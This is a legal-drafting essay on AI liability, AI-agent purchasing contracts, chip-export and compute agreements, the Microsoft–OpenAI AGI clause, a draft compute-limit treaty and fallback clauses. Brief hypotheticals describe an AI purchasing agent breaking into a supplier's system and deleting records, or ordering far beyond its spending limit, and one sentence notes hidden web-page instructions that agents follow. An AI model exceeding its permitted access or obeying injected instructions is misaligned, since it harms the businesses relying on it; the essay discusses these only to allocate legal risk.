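California has removed one defence without deciding what an AI system is. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The Assembly approved the final text 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

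The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban does not make anyone liable, so a plaintiff must still prove negligence, a defect or some other ground. A defendant can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

A company barred from arguing that its AI agent acted on its own may still be able to make part of that argument by disputing foreseeability. Suppose a hotel's AI purchasing agent breaks into a supplier's stock system and deletes its records. The hotel cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can use the same evidence of the agent's independence to argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. A legislature that wanted to prevent this could ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, rather than the agent's exact steps.

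Congress may also act. In September 2026, senators of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### Laws that deny AI systems personhood

Some states have decided that an AI system cannot hold rights or duties. Idaho barred personhood for AI, animals and inanimate objects in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of "person" in 2023, and Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood in 2024. In *Garcia*, the judge said in a footnote that the chatbot was not a "person" protected by the Bill of Rights.

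The main argument for such laws is that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability, as Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) warn in *Of, for, and by the People*. A company might let an AI "person" with no money run a dangerous business, so that victims could win in court and collect nothing. Punishing the AI might not deter it either.

Defenders of AI personhood reply that corporations are legal persons despite having no minds, and that the law can require them to hold capital. *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992) suggested that insurance might cover an AI system's liabilities. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) argues that if advanced systems with goals of their own could own property and make contracts, they would gain more from trading with people than from fighting them.

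The argument about liability is stronger for present AI agents, because a company decides what money each agent can spend. Salib and Goldstein's argument may matter more for future systems. But a state that denies AI systems personhood must still decide who pays, so it needs an attribution rule. People may also be able to evade its law. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow an AI system's decisions and then withdraw. The AI system would then control a company that is a legal person.

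Excluding AI from the word "person" can also weaken other statutes. If a state provides that "no person may practise medicine without a licence", a company might argue that its chatbot is not a person and that nobody at the company practised medicine. Article 10 of UNCITRAL's Model Law offers a solution for contracts. A party that breaks a legal rule is not excused merely because it used an automated system. A medical statute could adopt the same approach:

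> A person who uses an automated system to do something that requires a licence must hold that licence, whatever the legal status of the system.

### An unauthorised $50,000 order

Suppose a hotel uses an AI agent to buy supplies and sets a limit of $5,000 per order. The agent misreads a stock report and orders $50,000 of bed linen. The supplier ships it the same day. Undoing the order would cost $12,000, with $3,000 for delivery and return and $9,000 for the linen's loss in value.

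The hotel and the supplier could have prepared for this in a framework agreement that people on both sides signed:

> (1) *Attribution.* An order that the Agent places through the Hotel's account is the Hotel's act, whatever the Agent's legal status and even if the Hotel did not expect the order. (2) *Cancellation.* The Supplier must immediately email each order to the Hotel's manager. The Hotel may cancel an order above $5,000 within three working days of the email and must return the goods. If it does not cancel in time, its silence counts as its own acceptance of the order, whether or not the Agent's act bound it. (3) *Loss.* If the Hotel cancels, or a court holds that an order does not bind the Hotel, the Hotel must return the goods and pay the Supplier's delivery and return costs and any fall in the goods' value. It does not owe lost profit. (4) *Unusual orders.* The Hotel owes nothing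 under (3) if the order was more than five times its largest order in the previous year and the Supplier shipped before a person at the Hotel confirmed it. (5) *Independence.* The parties make the promises in (2) to (4) by signing this agreement, and those promises do not depend on the validity of any order. Nothing in this agreement is an admission that the Agent is or is not a legal person or an agent in law.

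One court might hold that the order binds the hotel because the agent was the hotel's tool and the supplier did not know about the $5,000 limit. The clause would then let the hotel cancel in time and pay $12,000. Otherwise, it would have to pay $50,000 for linen it does not need, or refuse the linen and owe damages that could include the supplier's profit.

Another court might hold that the order does not bind the hotel, perhaps because the supplier should have noticed the mistake. Without the clause, the supplier would get its linen back but probably bear the $12,000 itself. With the clause, the hotel pays that sum under the loss term, which rests on a promise people made, not on the agent's order.

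| Ruling | Without the clause | With the clause, if the hotel cancels in time |
|---|---|---|
| The order binds the hotel | The hotel pays $50,000, or damages if it refuses the linen | The hotel pays $12,000 |
| The order does not bind the hotel | The supplier probably bears $12,000 | The hotel pays $12,000 |

These results assume that the hotel's largest earlier order was $11,000, which puts the threshold for unusual orders at $55,000. If the largest order had been $8,000, the threshold would be $40,000 and the supplier would bear the $12,000 under both rulings, a risk it can avoid with a phone call.

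The term on silence matters if the manager ignores the email. Without that term, the hotel would owe $50,000 under the first ruling but only $12,000 under the second, so it would have a reason to go to court. Silence does not normally count as acceptance, but parties can usually agree beforehand that it will.

The attribution term should have one exception. A web page can contain hidden instructions that an AI agent follows as if its user had given them. If such instructions on the supplier's own page caused the order, the hotel should owe nothing.

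The hotel may also want to recover the $12,000 from the company that supplied the agent. If the vendor's terms limit its liability to a year's fees of $2,400, the hotel bears at least $9,600. A better term would depend on something the vendor controls:

> The Vendor must block any order above a limit that the Customer has entered in the Agent's settings. If the Vendor does not block it, the Vendor must reimburse the Customer's loss on that order, up to $100,000, whatever caused the Agent to place it.

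This covers a limit in the settings, which ordinary software can enforce, but not one that the hotel only wrote into its instructions to the agent, because the vendor cannot guarantee that a language model will follow them.

### Claims by people who signed nothing

Suppose the agent orders an industrial chemical instead of detergent, and the fumes injure a guest. The agreements between the hotel, the supplier and the vendor cannot reduce the guest's claim, because the guest did not agree to them.

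Several current plaintiffs are outsiders in the same way. A widow is suing OpenAI over the 2025 Florida State University shooting that killed her husband. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI may be able to defeat such claims, but only under general law. In a suit over the same shooting, it argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. In July a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation claim over false statements by Google's Bard chatbot, according to Claims Journal (2026). Bard's users would not have waived Starbuck's rights by accepting a disclaimer.

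Even someone who has signed a contract limiting liability may keep a claim. Under the new Product Liability Directive, no contract term can exclude or limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. California voids terms that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. A term that made "the Agent alone" responsible would fail because the agent cannot pay.

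The companies can still decide how to share the cost among themselves:

> *Claims by others.* Nothing in this agreement limits what an injured person may claim. If either party pays such a claim, the Vendor bears the share due to a defect in the Agent, and the Customer bears the share due to its own instructions or settings. If the parties cannot establish the cause within one year of the payment, each bears half. This applies whether the claim is for negligence, a defective product or anything else.

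If nobody can reconstruct why an AI agent acted as it did, the fallback is for the hotel and the vendor to split the loss equally. This gives a party that expects the agent's records to show it was more at fault a reason to lose them, so the contract should require both parties to preserve the records and make a party that destroys them bear the whole loss. The hotel also takes the risk that the vendor cannot pay when a claim arrives. Requiring the vendor to carry insurance reduces that risk, but only if the policy does not exclude harm caused by AI.

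## Compute agreements between companies and between states

A government can forbid a shipment of chips overnight, while a lawsuit over a compute agreement takes years, so the drafter has to plan for changes in regulation as well as court rulings. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips. The Trump administration revoked it and promised new restrictions, but had not issued them by December, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025). A contract signed that year had to work whether the old rule applied, no rule applied, or a new rule with unknown terms took effect.

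### Two CoreWeave contracts

CoreWeave rents out computing power and has filed some of its contracts with the US securities regulator. Its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta dates from December 2023, and the one with OpenAI from May 2025. The company redacted some terms, and in both contracts the separate order forms override the main text.

| Term | Meta, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When may CoreWeave suspend service? | In its "sole discretion" for emergency maintenance, security, or an official order or request that requires it | Only to obey a binding order or demand, for agreed outages, for force majeure or for unpaid fees |
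| Does the customer pay while an official order suspends service? | The suspension term gives no relief | No, unless the customer's own breach was the sole cause |
| Whom does force majeure excuse? | CoreWeave | Either party, but not from paying |
| When may the customer leave because of force majeure? | After a redacted period | After 30 consecutive days |
| Which law governs? | New York | New York |

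Both contracts include government action under force majeure, the legal term for events outside a party's control, but neither published text has a separate clause on changes in the law.

That leaves a gap in the OpenAI contract. CoreWeave may suspend service to obey an injunction or a "legally binding demand from a regulatory agency", but a new export regulation that applies to everyone is arguably neither. CoreWeave would then need the force majeure clause, which covers "government actions or restrictions, or any other similar unforeseeable event". The word "other" suggests that the government action must be unforeseeable too. OpenAI could argue that, after several years of changing chip rules, one more change was foreseeable. CoreWeave would still have to obey the regulation, but it might owe damages for doing so. A trigger that covers any change in the law, "whether or not the parties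 could have foreseen it", would remove that argument.

The clause also protects OpenAI less than it seems to, because it excuses payment only for services that CoreWeave does not perform. If the government ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model, as it ordered Anthropic to withdraw two in June 2026, OpenAI would still owe the fees because CoreWeave would still be running the servers.

OpenAI also promises not to re-export the services "in contradiction with such laws and regulations". In the contract, "such laws" refers to sanctions, which the Treasury administers, and not to the controls on chips, which the Commerce Department administers. OpenAI's general duty to obey all applicable laws probably covers those controls, but CoreWeave's standard terms for its ARENA service are clearer because they name export and re-export controls.

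OpenAI makes this promise "continuously", so a change in sanctions could put it in breach even if its own conduct stayed the same. The Meta contract defines applicable law to include later amendments and replacements.

The two severability clauses are identical, and neither supplies a replacement for an invalid term. If a new rule made it unlawful to provide a particular chip, the contract would still be valid, but the customer would have no right to a different chip. Choosing New York law does not help either, since the parties cannot choose which export controls apply to them.

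### Other ways to share the risk

Cerebras' *Master Services Agreement* (2023) with G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, has to work in more than one legal system. In other jurisdictions, its English legal terms also cover whatever "most nearly approximates" them there. References to a regulator include any body that takes over its functions. The agreement defines a sanctioned country as one under a general embargo and lists six examples as of the signing date, including Syria. The list is only illustrative, so a listed country can fall outside the definition when the embargoes on it end.

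G42 can end an order early, without proving that anything has gone wrong, by paying the compensation fixed in that order. Cerebras can end an order if it proves that G42's material violation of the law was the main cause of its difficulty in performing. This right would not apply if a government withdrew an export permission for its own reasons.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX does not use triggers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either side can leave on 90 days' notice. At the full rate, the notice period costs about $3.75 billion. Neither side has to prove that the law has changed before leaving, but SpaceX could end the contract without a reason, and Anthropic would have three months to replace the computing capacity.

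CoreWeave has also arranged a backup buyer. Under a $6.3 billion deal that runs until 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). This protects CoreWeave if demand falls. If export law changes, the protection depends on whether Nvidia may lawfully use the capacity.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and artificial general intelligence

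Microsoft and OpenAI made some of their rights depend on an event that people may never agree has happened. It is easier to tell when a new export rule has been issued, because it has a publication date.

Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and received rights to its technology. Some of those rights were to end when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI publicly defines AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. The definition does not specify which tasks count, or how well the system must perform the rest.

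Under the original arrangement, OpenAI's board decided whether the company had reached AGI, so OpenAI controlled the decision that would release it from obligations to Microsoft. Microsoft could have sued, since a party with this kind of discretion must often use it in good faith, but Microsoft would have had to prove bad faith on a question that divides experts. Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft even after declaring AGI* mentions claims that OpenAI planned to declare AGI early by releasing a coding agent that outperformed an advanced human programmer.

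The companies also had a financial test. The programmer Simon Willison, who has traced the clause's history, quotes a report that documents tied AGI to systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. Profit is easier to check than general intelligence, but deciding whether a system is "capable of generating" that much still requires a forecast. Profit is also different from generality, because a fairly narrow product could earn that much and a very general system might not.

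In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to OpenAI, Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032, even for models built after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. These end dates limited what either side could gain from a dispute. But TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* notes that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would continue until the panel verified AGI. A large sum therefore still depended on the panel's decision.

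The panel could stop a premature declaration of AGI, but it could act only after OpenAI had made one. This addressed the main risk, because OpenAI had more to gain from declaring too early than too late. OpenAI did have one reason to wait, since until a declaration Microsoft had to stay within computing limits if it used OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself. The companies did not publish how they would choose the panel, what definition it would apply or what would happen if its members could not agree.

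In February 2026 OpenAI said these terms were unchanged, but in April the companies dropped the AGI condition. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI makes capped revenue-share payments through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

| Version | Who decides whether AGI exists? | What happens if the parties disagree? |
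|---|---|---|
| Original | OpenAI's board | Microsoft has to challenge the decision |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | The panel decides, and some rights end on fixed dates anyway |
| April 2026 | Nobody needs to | The remaining payments and licence follow fixed dates |

The companies chose certainty over a closer fit with events, as EU legislators did when they fixed the start of the high-risk rules. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2027, Microsoft will keep a licence that the original deal might have ended. A drafter who cannot accept that result can keep the trigger and add a long-stop date, but should also define the triggering event by a test that an outsider can run.

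### Separating the parts of a treaty

Two companies can ask a court whether the rest of their contract survives, but governments often have no such court, so the default rules matter more. Those rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States has signed but never ratified it, although it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Under Article 44, a state that uses a right to withdraw from a treaty must normally leave the whole treaty. The same applies if it relies on one of the Convention's grounds for ending or suspending a treaty, such as a fundamental change of circumstances. A state can rely on such a ground against particular clauses alone only if the ground concerns just those clauses and they meet three conditions:

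1. The rest of the treaty can be applied without them.
2. They were not an essential basis of the other parties' consent to the treaty as a whole.
3. Continuing with the rest would not be unjust.

The second condition resembles the American question of whether a legislature would have passed the rest of a statute on its own. It is stricter in one respect, because the clauses must not have been essential to any other party. Article 44 allows no separation if a state was coerced into the treaty or if the treaty conflicts with a fundamental rule of international law, such as the ban on genocide.

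Article 60 covers material breach separately and may allow the other parties to suspend a treaty in whole or in part. The states can also replace the default rules with their own separability clause.

### A draft treaty with compute limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published a draft in 2025 called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training until it can continue safely. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It also requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and restricts research that could lead to superintelligence.

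The chip limit partly backs up the training limit. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. An unmonitored cluster of 16 chips would therefore reach the limit after

10^24 / (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

or about five years. But if someone could train one model efficiently across 60 such clusters in different buildings, the same run would take about a month. A drafter should not assume that the training limit could survive without inspections that look for hidden networks of small clusters.

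If better training methods later made 10^24 operations far more dangerous, one party might argue that this fundamental change releases it from the training limit but not from the rest of the treaty. The argument would probably fail under Article 44, because the limit was an essential reason for the others to join. International courts also very rarely accept claims of fundamental change. A clause on sharing the benefits of safe AI would be easier to separate from the rest of the treaty, though a poorer country might have joined mainly for those benefits.

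The research restrictions have a different weakness. If an American court held that they violated the First Amendment, the United States could not enforce them at home but would still owe them to the other parties. Under Article 27 of the Convention, a state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. Article 44 would not help, because an ordinary constitutional ruling of this kind is not a ground for ending a treaty. The treaty needs its own fallback:

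> *Research.* If a State's courts prevent it from enforcing the research restrictions, it remains bound by every other provision. Within 60 days it must end public funding for the restricted research and end that research's access to monitored clusters. *Linked provisions.* The training limit, the monitoring of clusters and the inspections apply only together. If a State is lawfully released from one of them, the parties must meet within 14 days. The other two continue to bind every State for 180 days after that meeting.

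Denying money and chips might survive a free speech challenge that would defeat a ban on research, though a court could also object to the funding condition. Governments have 180 days to repair the treaty before the limits end.

### Applying a treaty before ratification

Ratifying a treaty can take years, and a state that expects a training limit has a reason to train its largest models before the limit takes effect. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states can partly solve this by agreeing to apply a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force (provisional application). Unless they agree otherwise, a state can stop applying the treaty provisionally by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

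A qualification in the Energy Charter Treaty led to years of litigation. Each signatory agreed to apply the treaty provisionally to the extent that this was "not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations". Russia signed in 1994 and announced in 2009 that it would not ratify. Former shareholders of the oil company Yukos used the treaty to claim compensation for the company's destruction, and arbitrators awarded them more than $50 billion in 2014. Russia argued that its own law did not allow this kind of arbitration, so the duty to arbitrate had never applied provisionally. A Dutch court set the awards aside on that basis in 2016, and an appeal court restored them in 2020.

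A compute treaty with the same wording would invite the same dispute, this time about whether a government had to admit inspectors to a private data centre. The default right to leave is also dangerous. A state could use provisional application to hold back its rivals while it prepared a large cluster, then notify them that it would not ratify and start training the same day. A drafter can deal with both problems:

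> *Provisional application.* From the date of signature, each State must apply the training limit, register its clusters and admit inspectors. When it signs, it must list any law that prevents it from doing so. It may not rely on an unlisted law. A State may end provisional application only by giving 12 months' notice, and inspections continue during that time.

A government that needs legislation before it can admit inspectors would have to list that obstacle, and the other governments could then decide whether to wait. An American president might still lack the power to apply the whole list without Congress.

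### The US–UAE chip partnership

Real arrangements between governments on AI chips are much looser. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI Acceleration Partnership. Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* describes a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. It cites American press reports that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors a year until 2027, and possibly until 2030.

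Chip exports under the partnership still needed licences. In October 2025 the rules for foreign customers such as G42 were still undefined, according to Semafor's *US chipmaker and key Abu Dhabi AI partner plots UAE expansion*. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that the first licence covered only chips for American companies with data centres in the UAE. On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 advanced chips each for G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, according to Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026).

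Articles 25 and 44 apply only to treaties, and the governments probably did not intend the partnership to be one. The articles are also less necessary here, because each licence is independent of the others. The United States could withdraw G42's permission and leave the American operators' chips in place without having to decide whether the two parts were separable. The governments also began to cooperate before the detailed rules existed, much as states do under provisional application.

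This flexibility mostly favours the United States. The UAE can build a campus on the basis of a political promise, but a licence depends on American law and on officials who may change their minds. Delay alone could also shrink the reported quota. If no licences arrived for a year, the UAE would lose 500,000 chips unless it could carry the unused quota forward. A firmer agreement would specify whether unused quota carries forward and set a deadline for deciding on each application.

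The licences in turn depend partly on a private company's rules. G42 announced that its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern how it uses the chips and is approved under Commerce Department guidelines. An agreement that relies on such a system should specify what happens to chips already in Abu Dhabi if the Department withdraws that approval or G42 changes the system. Stopping new deliveries would not affect the chips G42 already has.

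### A clause for a withdrawn export permission

Suppose a supplier agrees to sell AI chips to a foreign buyer under an export permission that the government may withdraw. The contract could provide:

> (1) *Trigger.* This clause applies if a government withdraws, suspends or refuses to renew an export permission for the Chips, or changes the law so that the Supplier needs a permission it does not have. It applies even if the parties could have foreseen this. (2) *Suspension.* The Supplier must stop every delivery, service and remote connection that has become unlawful. The Buyer owes nothing for what it does not receive. (3) *Substitute location.* Within 30 days, the Supplier must propose another site for the undelivered Chips. It may use the site only if the licensing authority confirms in writing that the Buyer may use the Chips there, including remotely. (4) *Lower tier.* If the authority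 approves no site within 90 days of the suspension, the Supplier must offer less powerful chips that the Buyer may lawfully receive, priced in proportion to their performance. The authority must first approve the total number. (5) *Termination.* If the parties have agreed on no substitute within 180 days of the suspension, either may end the contract for the undelivered Chips. The Buyer must pay for the Chips it has accepted and for the Supplier's proven loss on reselling the others, up to 10% of their price. The Supplier must refund the balance within 30 days or, if sanctions forbid that, hold it as the law requires. (6) *Resumption.* If the Supplier regains permission before the contract ends, the original deliveries resume, except for Chips already replaced. (7) *Fault.* A party whose breach of export law caused the withdrawal bears both parties' proven losses, without the 10% limit.

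The payment term resembles the one in Cerebras' *Purchase Order* (2023) to G42, under which most invoices depend on how many units G42 has accepted. Suppose the buyer orders 10,000 chips at $30,000 each and pays $120 million in advance. The government withdraws the permission after the buyer has accepted 3,000 chips, worth $90 million. No substitute is available, and the supplier resells the other 7,000 at a loss of $12 million.

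refund = $120 million − $90 million − $12 million = $18 million

The buyer's share of the resale loss is limited to $21 million, or 10% of the price of the undelivered chips. If the loss had been $40 million, the buyer would have received $9 million and the supplier would have borne $19 million. The parties can choose a different percentage, but they should set some limit, because without one the buyer carries nearly all the political risk. If the buyer pays nothing toward the loss, the supplier carries nearly all of that risk and will probably charge more for each chip.

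### When the substitute defeats the control

Both companies want the deal to survive, but the government may have withdrawn permission to stop it. A fallback that works well for the companies can therefore undo the government's control.

Moving the chips to a secure data centre outside the buyer's country addresses a government's fear that they will be smuggled out of that country. It does not keep the buyer from training powerful models, because the buyer can run the same training on them over the internet. The clause on substitute locations therefore requires approval of both the site and the buyer's use of the chips.

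A buyer can make up for less powerful chips by buying more of them. Replacing 1,000 restricted chips with 3,000 that are each a third as powerful gives the buyer the same nominal computing power. Connecting more chips wastes some of that power and uses more electricity, but a determined buyer may accept this. The authority therefore has to approve the total number of chips, even if each one is legal to export.

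Early delivery is easier to overlook. Cerebras' purchase order allows the company to "deliver ahead of this schedule", an ordinary term that usually suits both sides. If a government announces that a permission will end in 60 days, the same term lets a supplier ship the whole order before then. The parties could agree to suspend early delivery once the government has announced a withdrawal, but neither has much reason to suggest it, so the government should write that limit into the permission itself. It should also forbid resale to the buyer's affiliates, because the clause gives the supplier a reason to find another customer quickly.

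The most dangerous fallback in a treaty may be the right to suspend it after another party's breach. If one state exceeds the training limit and the others suspend their own limits in response, every state may soon be racing to train larger models. A better sequence would start with extra inspections and a halt to chip exports to the violator, and would lift the limits only if those measures failed. Other states may doubt that they could catch up with the violator after that delay. They could keep a reserve of chips in monitored storage to help them catch up, but a state could also use its reserve to break the treaty first.

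## Testing a draft against possible rulings

A list of legal assumptions shows which terms are at risk, but not what happens if two of them fail together. The last step in drafting is to work through the possible rulings on paper:

1. Turn each assumption into a question that a court could answer yes or no.
2. Write out every combination of answers. Three questions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.
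3. For each combination, apply the draft literally and note which duties survive and who can enforce them.
4. Note when each duty starts and stops, and look for periods that no duty covers.

### Eight combinations for a state bill

The earlier state bill, for example, would require AI developers to publish risk assessments (Section 4) and report serious incidents. If a court blocked publication, developers would have to give the state test records instead. The bill relies on three legal assumptions: that the state may require published assessments, that it may demand test records, and that federal law allows it to require incident reports.

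| Published assessments allowed? | Demand for records allowed? | Incident reports allowed? | Duties that survive | Who enforces them | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Assessments, reports | State | None |
| Yes | No | Yes | Assessments, reports | State | None |
| Yes | Yes | No | Assessments | State | No reports until a federal rule requires them |
| Yes | No | No | Assessments | State | No reports until a federal rule requires them |
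| No | Yes | Yes | Records, reports | State | Tests from before the order |
| No | Yes | No | Records | State | Tests from before the order, and no reports until a federal rule requires them |
| No | No | Yes | Reports | State | No check before release until the legislature acts |
| No | No | No | None | Nobody | No duties until the legislature or Congress acts |

The eight combinations produce only six different results, because the answer on records does not matter while the duty to publish stands.

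The table also exposes a mistake in the bill. A developer must keep its test results only "while a court order prevents" enforcement, so a developer that deleted them the day before the order has nothing to show. A better version starts the duty to keep records at once:

> *Records.* From the date this Act takes effect, each developer must keep the results of its safety tests for five years. While a court order prevents the State from enforcing Section 4 against a developer, that developer must show those results to the Department on request.

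Another gap opens when the order ends. The duty to publish returns only for models released more than 60 days later, so a model released while the order was in force never gets an assessment. The legislature can accept that or require a late assessment for any model still on sale.

If an injunction protects only the company that sued, the fifth row of the table applies to that company and the first row applies to its competitors. So the drafter should check the table separately for each group that a ruling might treat differently.

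### Conduct before the ruling

A ruling can also leave it unclear whether a law was valid in the past. When the Supreme Court removed the exemption for debt collectors from the federal ban on automated calls in 2020, it did not settle whether the ban had been valid between 2015, when Congress added the exemption, and the ruling. A contractor for Realgy, an energy company, had made such calls in 2019, and a woman who received them sued.

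The trial judge dismissed the case because she thought the ban had been unconstitutional until the Supreme Court struck down the exemption. The Sixth Circuit reversed in 2021, reasoning that the exemption had never been valid law, so the ban had applied to Realgy all along.

A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Lindenbaum v. Realgy, LLC*, accepts the result but not the reasoning. Congress could lawfully have banned all the calls or allowed the debt collectors' calls. Only the combination was invalid, and the Constitution does not determine which half to strike down. A court has to choose, and it is hard to see how its choice could have been the law five years earlier. The comment supports the result only because the exemption was a later amendment, and an invalid amendment leaves the original law in place.

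Many AI laws exempt small developers from the start, so that narrower reason would not apply to them. The drafter can settle the point directly:

> *Past conduct.* If a court holds an exemption invalid, nobody owes a penalty for relying on it before the date of the ruling. The duty applies throughout to developers outside the exemption.

Justice Gorsuch objected to a similar split in the robocall case because protecting only the debt collectors would repeat the unequal treatment that made the law invalid. The Sixth Circuit saw no such problem, since the protection would depend on who had fair notice. The clause is not certain to work, but it gives developers fair notice.

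Courts sometimes allow time to switch to a fallback. After the Supreme Court struck down the Comptroller General's role in federal budget cuts in 1986, Congress had 60 days to respond, according to Budget Counsel's *Cyclopedia of Congressional Budget Law*. But the EU's Court of Justice allowed no time when it struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States (CJEU 2020, abstract). If a rule would need a transition period, the draft should include one.

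### How much a fallback adds

The table shows what each combination of rulings would do, but not how likely that combination is. Rough probabilities can help a drafter decide whether a fallback is worth including. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose a model licence forbids impersonation. The developer can enforce the ban through copyright, which has a 30% chance of holding, or through a contract, which has a 60% chance. If the two chances are independent, the contract matters in the 70% of cases where copyright fails, and it succeeds in 60% of those:

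0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.72

The ban therefore has a 72% chance of being enforceable. But a court that finds no copyright in the weights may then hold that federal law preempts the contract claim. If losing on copyright cuts the contract's chance to 40%, the total is lower:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58

The fallback now adds 28 percentage points instead of 42. A drafter who consults a colleague about the contract claim needs to ask how likely it is to succeed after the copyright claim has failed, because its overall chance of success would be misleading.

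Better drafting can reduce this dependence, though it can't remove the risk of preemption. For example, the draft could tie acceptance to a click instead of to the exercise of rights. If that raised the contract's chance from 40% to 50%, the total would rise to 65%.

The dependence can also help the developer if a court follows the *Dunlap* ruling that federal law did not preempt a claim about ideas. If losing on copyright raised the contract claim's chance of success to 75%, the total chance of success would be 82.5%.

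Against a stranger who never accepted the licence, the chance stays at 30%.

Nobody can estimate such chances precisely, so it is more honest to give a range. If the contract's chance after a loss on copyright is anywhere between 20% and 60%, the total is between 44% and 72%. A developer that would refuse to publish the weights at either total does not need a better estimate.

### A weakness shared with the main rule

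Meta's transfers of Facebook data show the damage a shared weakness can do. EU law generally prohibits companies from sending personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. Privacy Shield allowed transfers to the United States, and companies could also use standard contractual clauses, which are promises between the sender and the recipient.

*EU-US Data Transfers* (Wahl, 2020) reports that in July 2020 the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield but upheld the standard clauses. The data still had to receive protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Meta transferred data under the clauses and added its own safeguards. In May 2023, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2023) announced that these arrangements did not address the risks the Court had identified. It fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered the company to suspend the transfers.

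The clauses were valid, but they did not solve the problems that had invalidated Privacy Shield. Two companies cannot change US surveillance law, or the lack of legal remedies against it, by signing a contract.

The same fallback may survive a different ruling. Privacy Shield's successor, the Data Privacy Framework, relies on the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as an independent regulator. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove an FTC commissioner without cause. The privacy group noyb argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that this destroys the Framework's legal basis. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that EU and US officials disagree. A European Commission official added that the ruling does not affect the standard clauses,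 because other institutions oversee them.

That is a good answer to *Slaughter*, but it would not help with every challenge. A French member of parliament has asked the Court of Justice to annul the Framework because of bulk data collection by US intelligence agencies and doubts about the body that hears complaints. If he wins on those grounds, companies that switch to the standard clauses could end up in Meta's position.

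A drafter can find weaknesses shared by the main rule and the fallback by listing the assumptions behind each separately. If an assumption appears in both lists, the fallback does not protect against that assumption being wrong.

### A trigger that nobody can declare

A common warning sign is a phrase that does not name the person or body responsible, such as "is invalidated" or "becomes unavailable". The fallback in the 1985 budget law, as quoted in *Bowsher v. Synar*, applied if certain procedures "are invalidated". Those words do not specify which court must rule, or whether a ruling under appeal counts. This caused little trouble because the Supreme Court decided the case within seven months of the law's passage.

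Idaho's ban on abortion, which Bruhl quotes, had a more precise trigger. It took effect 30 days after the US Supreme Court issued its judgment in a decision restoring the states' authority to prohibit abortion. The law set a clear date but did not name anyone to decide whether a ruling had restored that authority. The Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* completely in 2022, so there was little to dispute. If the Court had allowed bans only after 15 weeks of pregnancy, doctors and prosecutors could have disagreed about whether Idaho's ban was in force.

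### A substitute that rewards a lawsuit

If the substitute is much easier to comply with than the main rule, a regulated company has a reason to attack the main rule. In the state bill, suppose publishing assessments costs a developer $5 million a year, while keeping test records costs $1 million. A lawsuit costs $3 million and has a 40% chance of blocking the duty to publish for five years. With these invented figures, the expected gain from suing is

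0.40 × 5 × ($5 million − $1 million) − $3 million = $5 million

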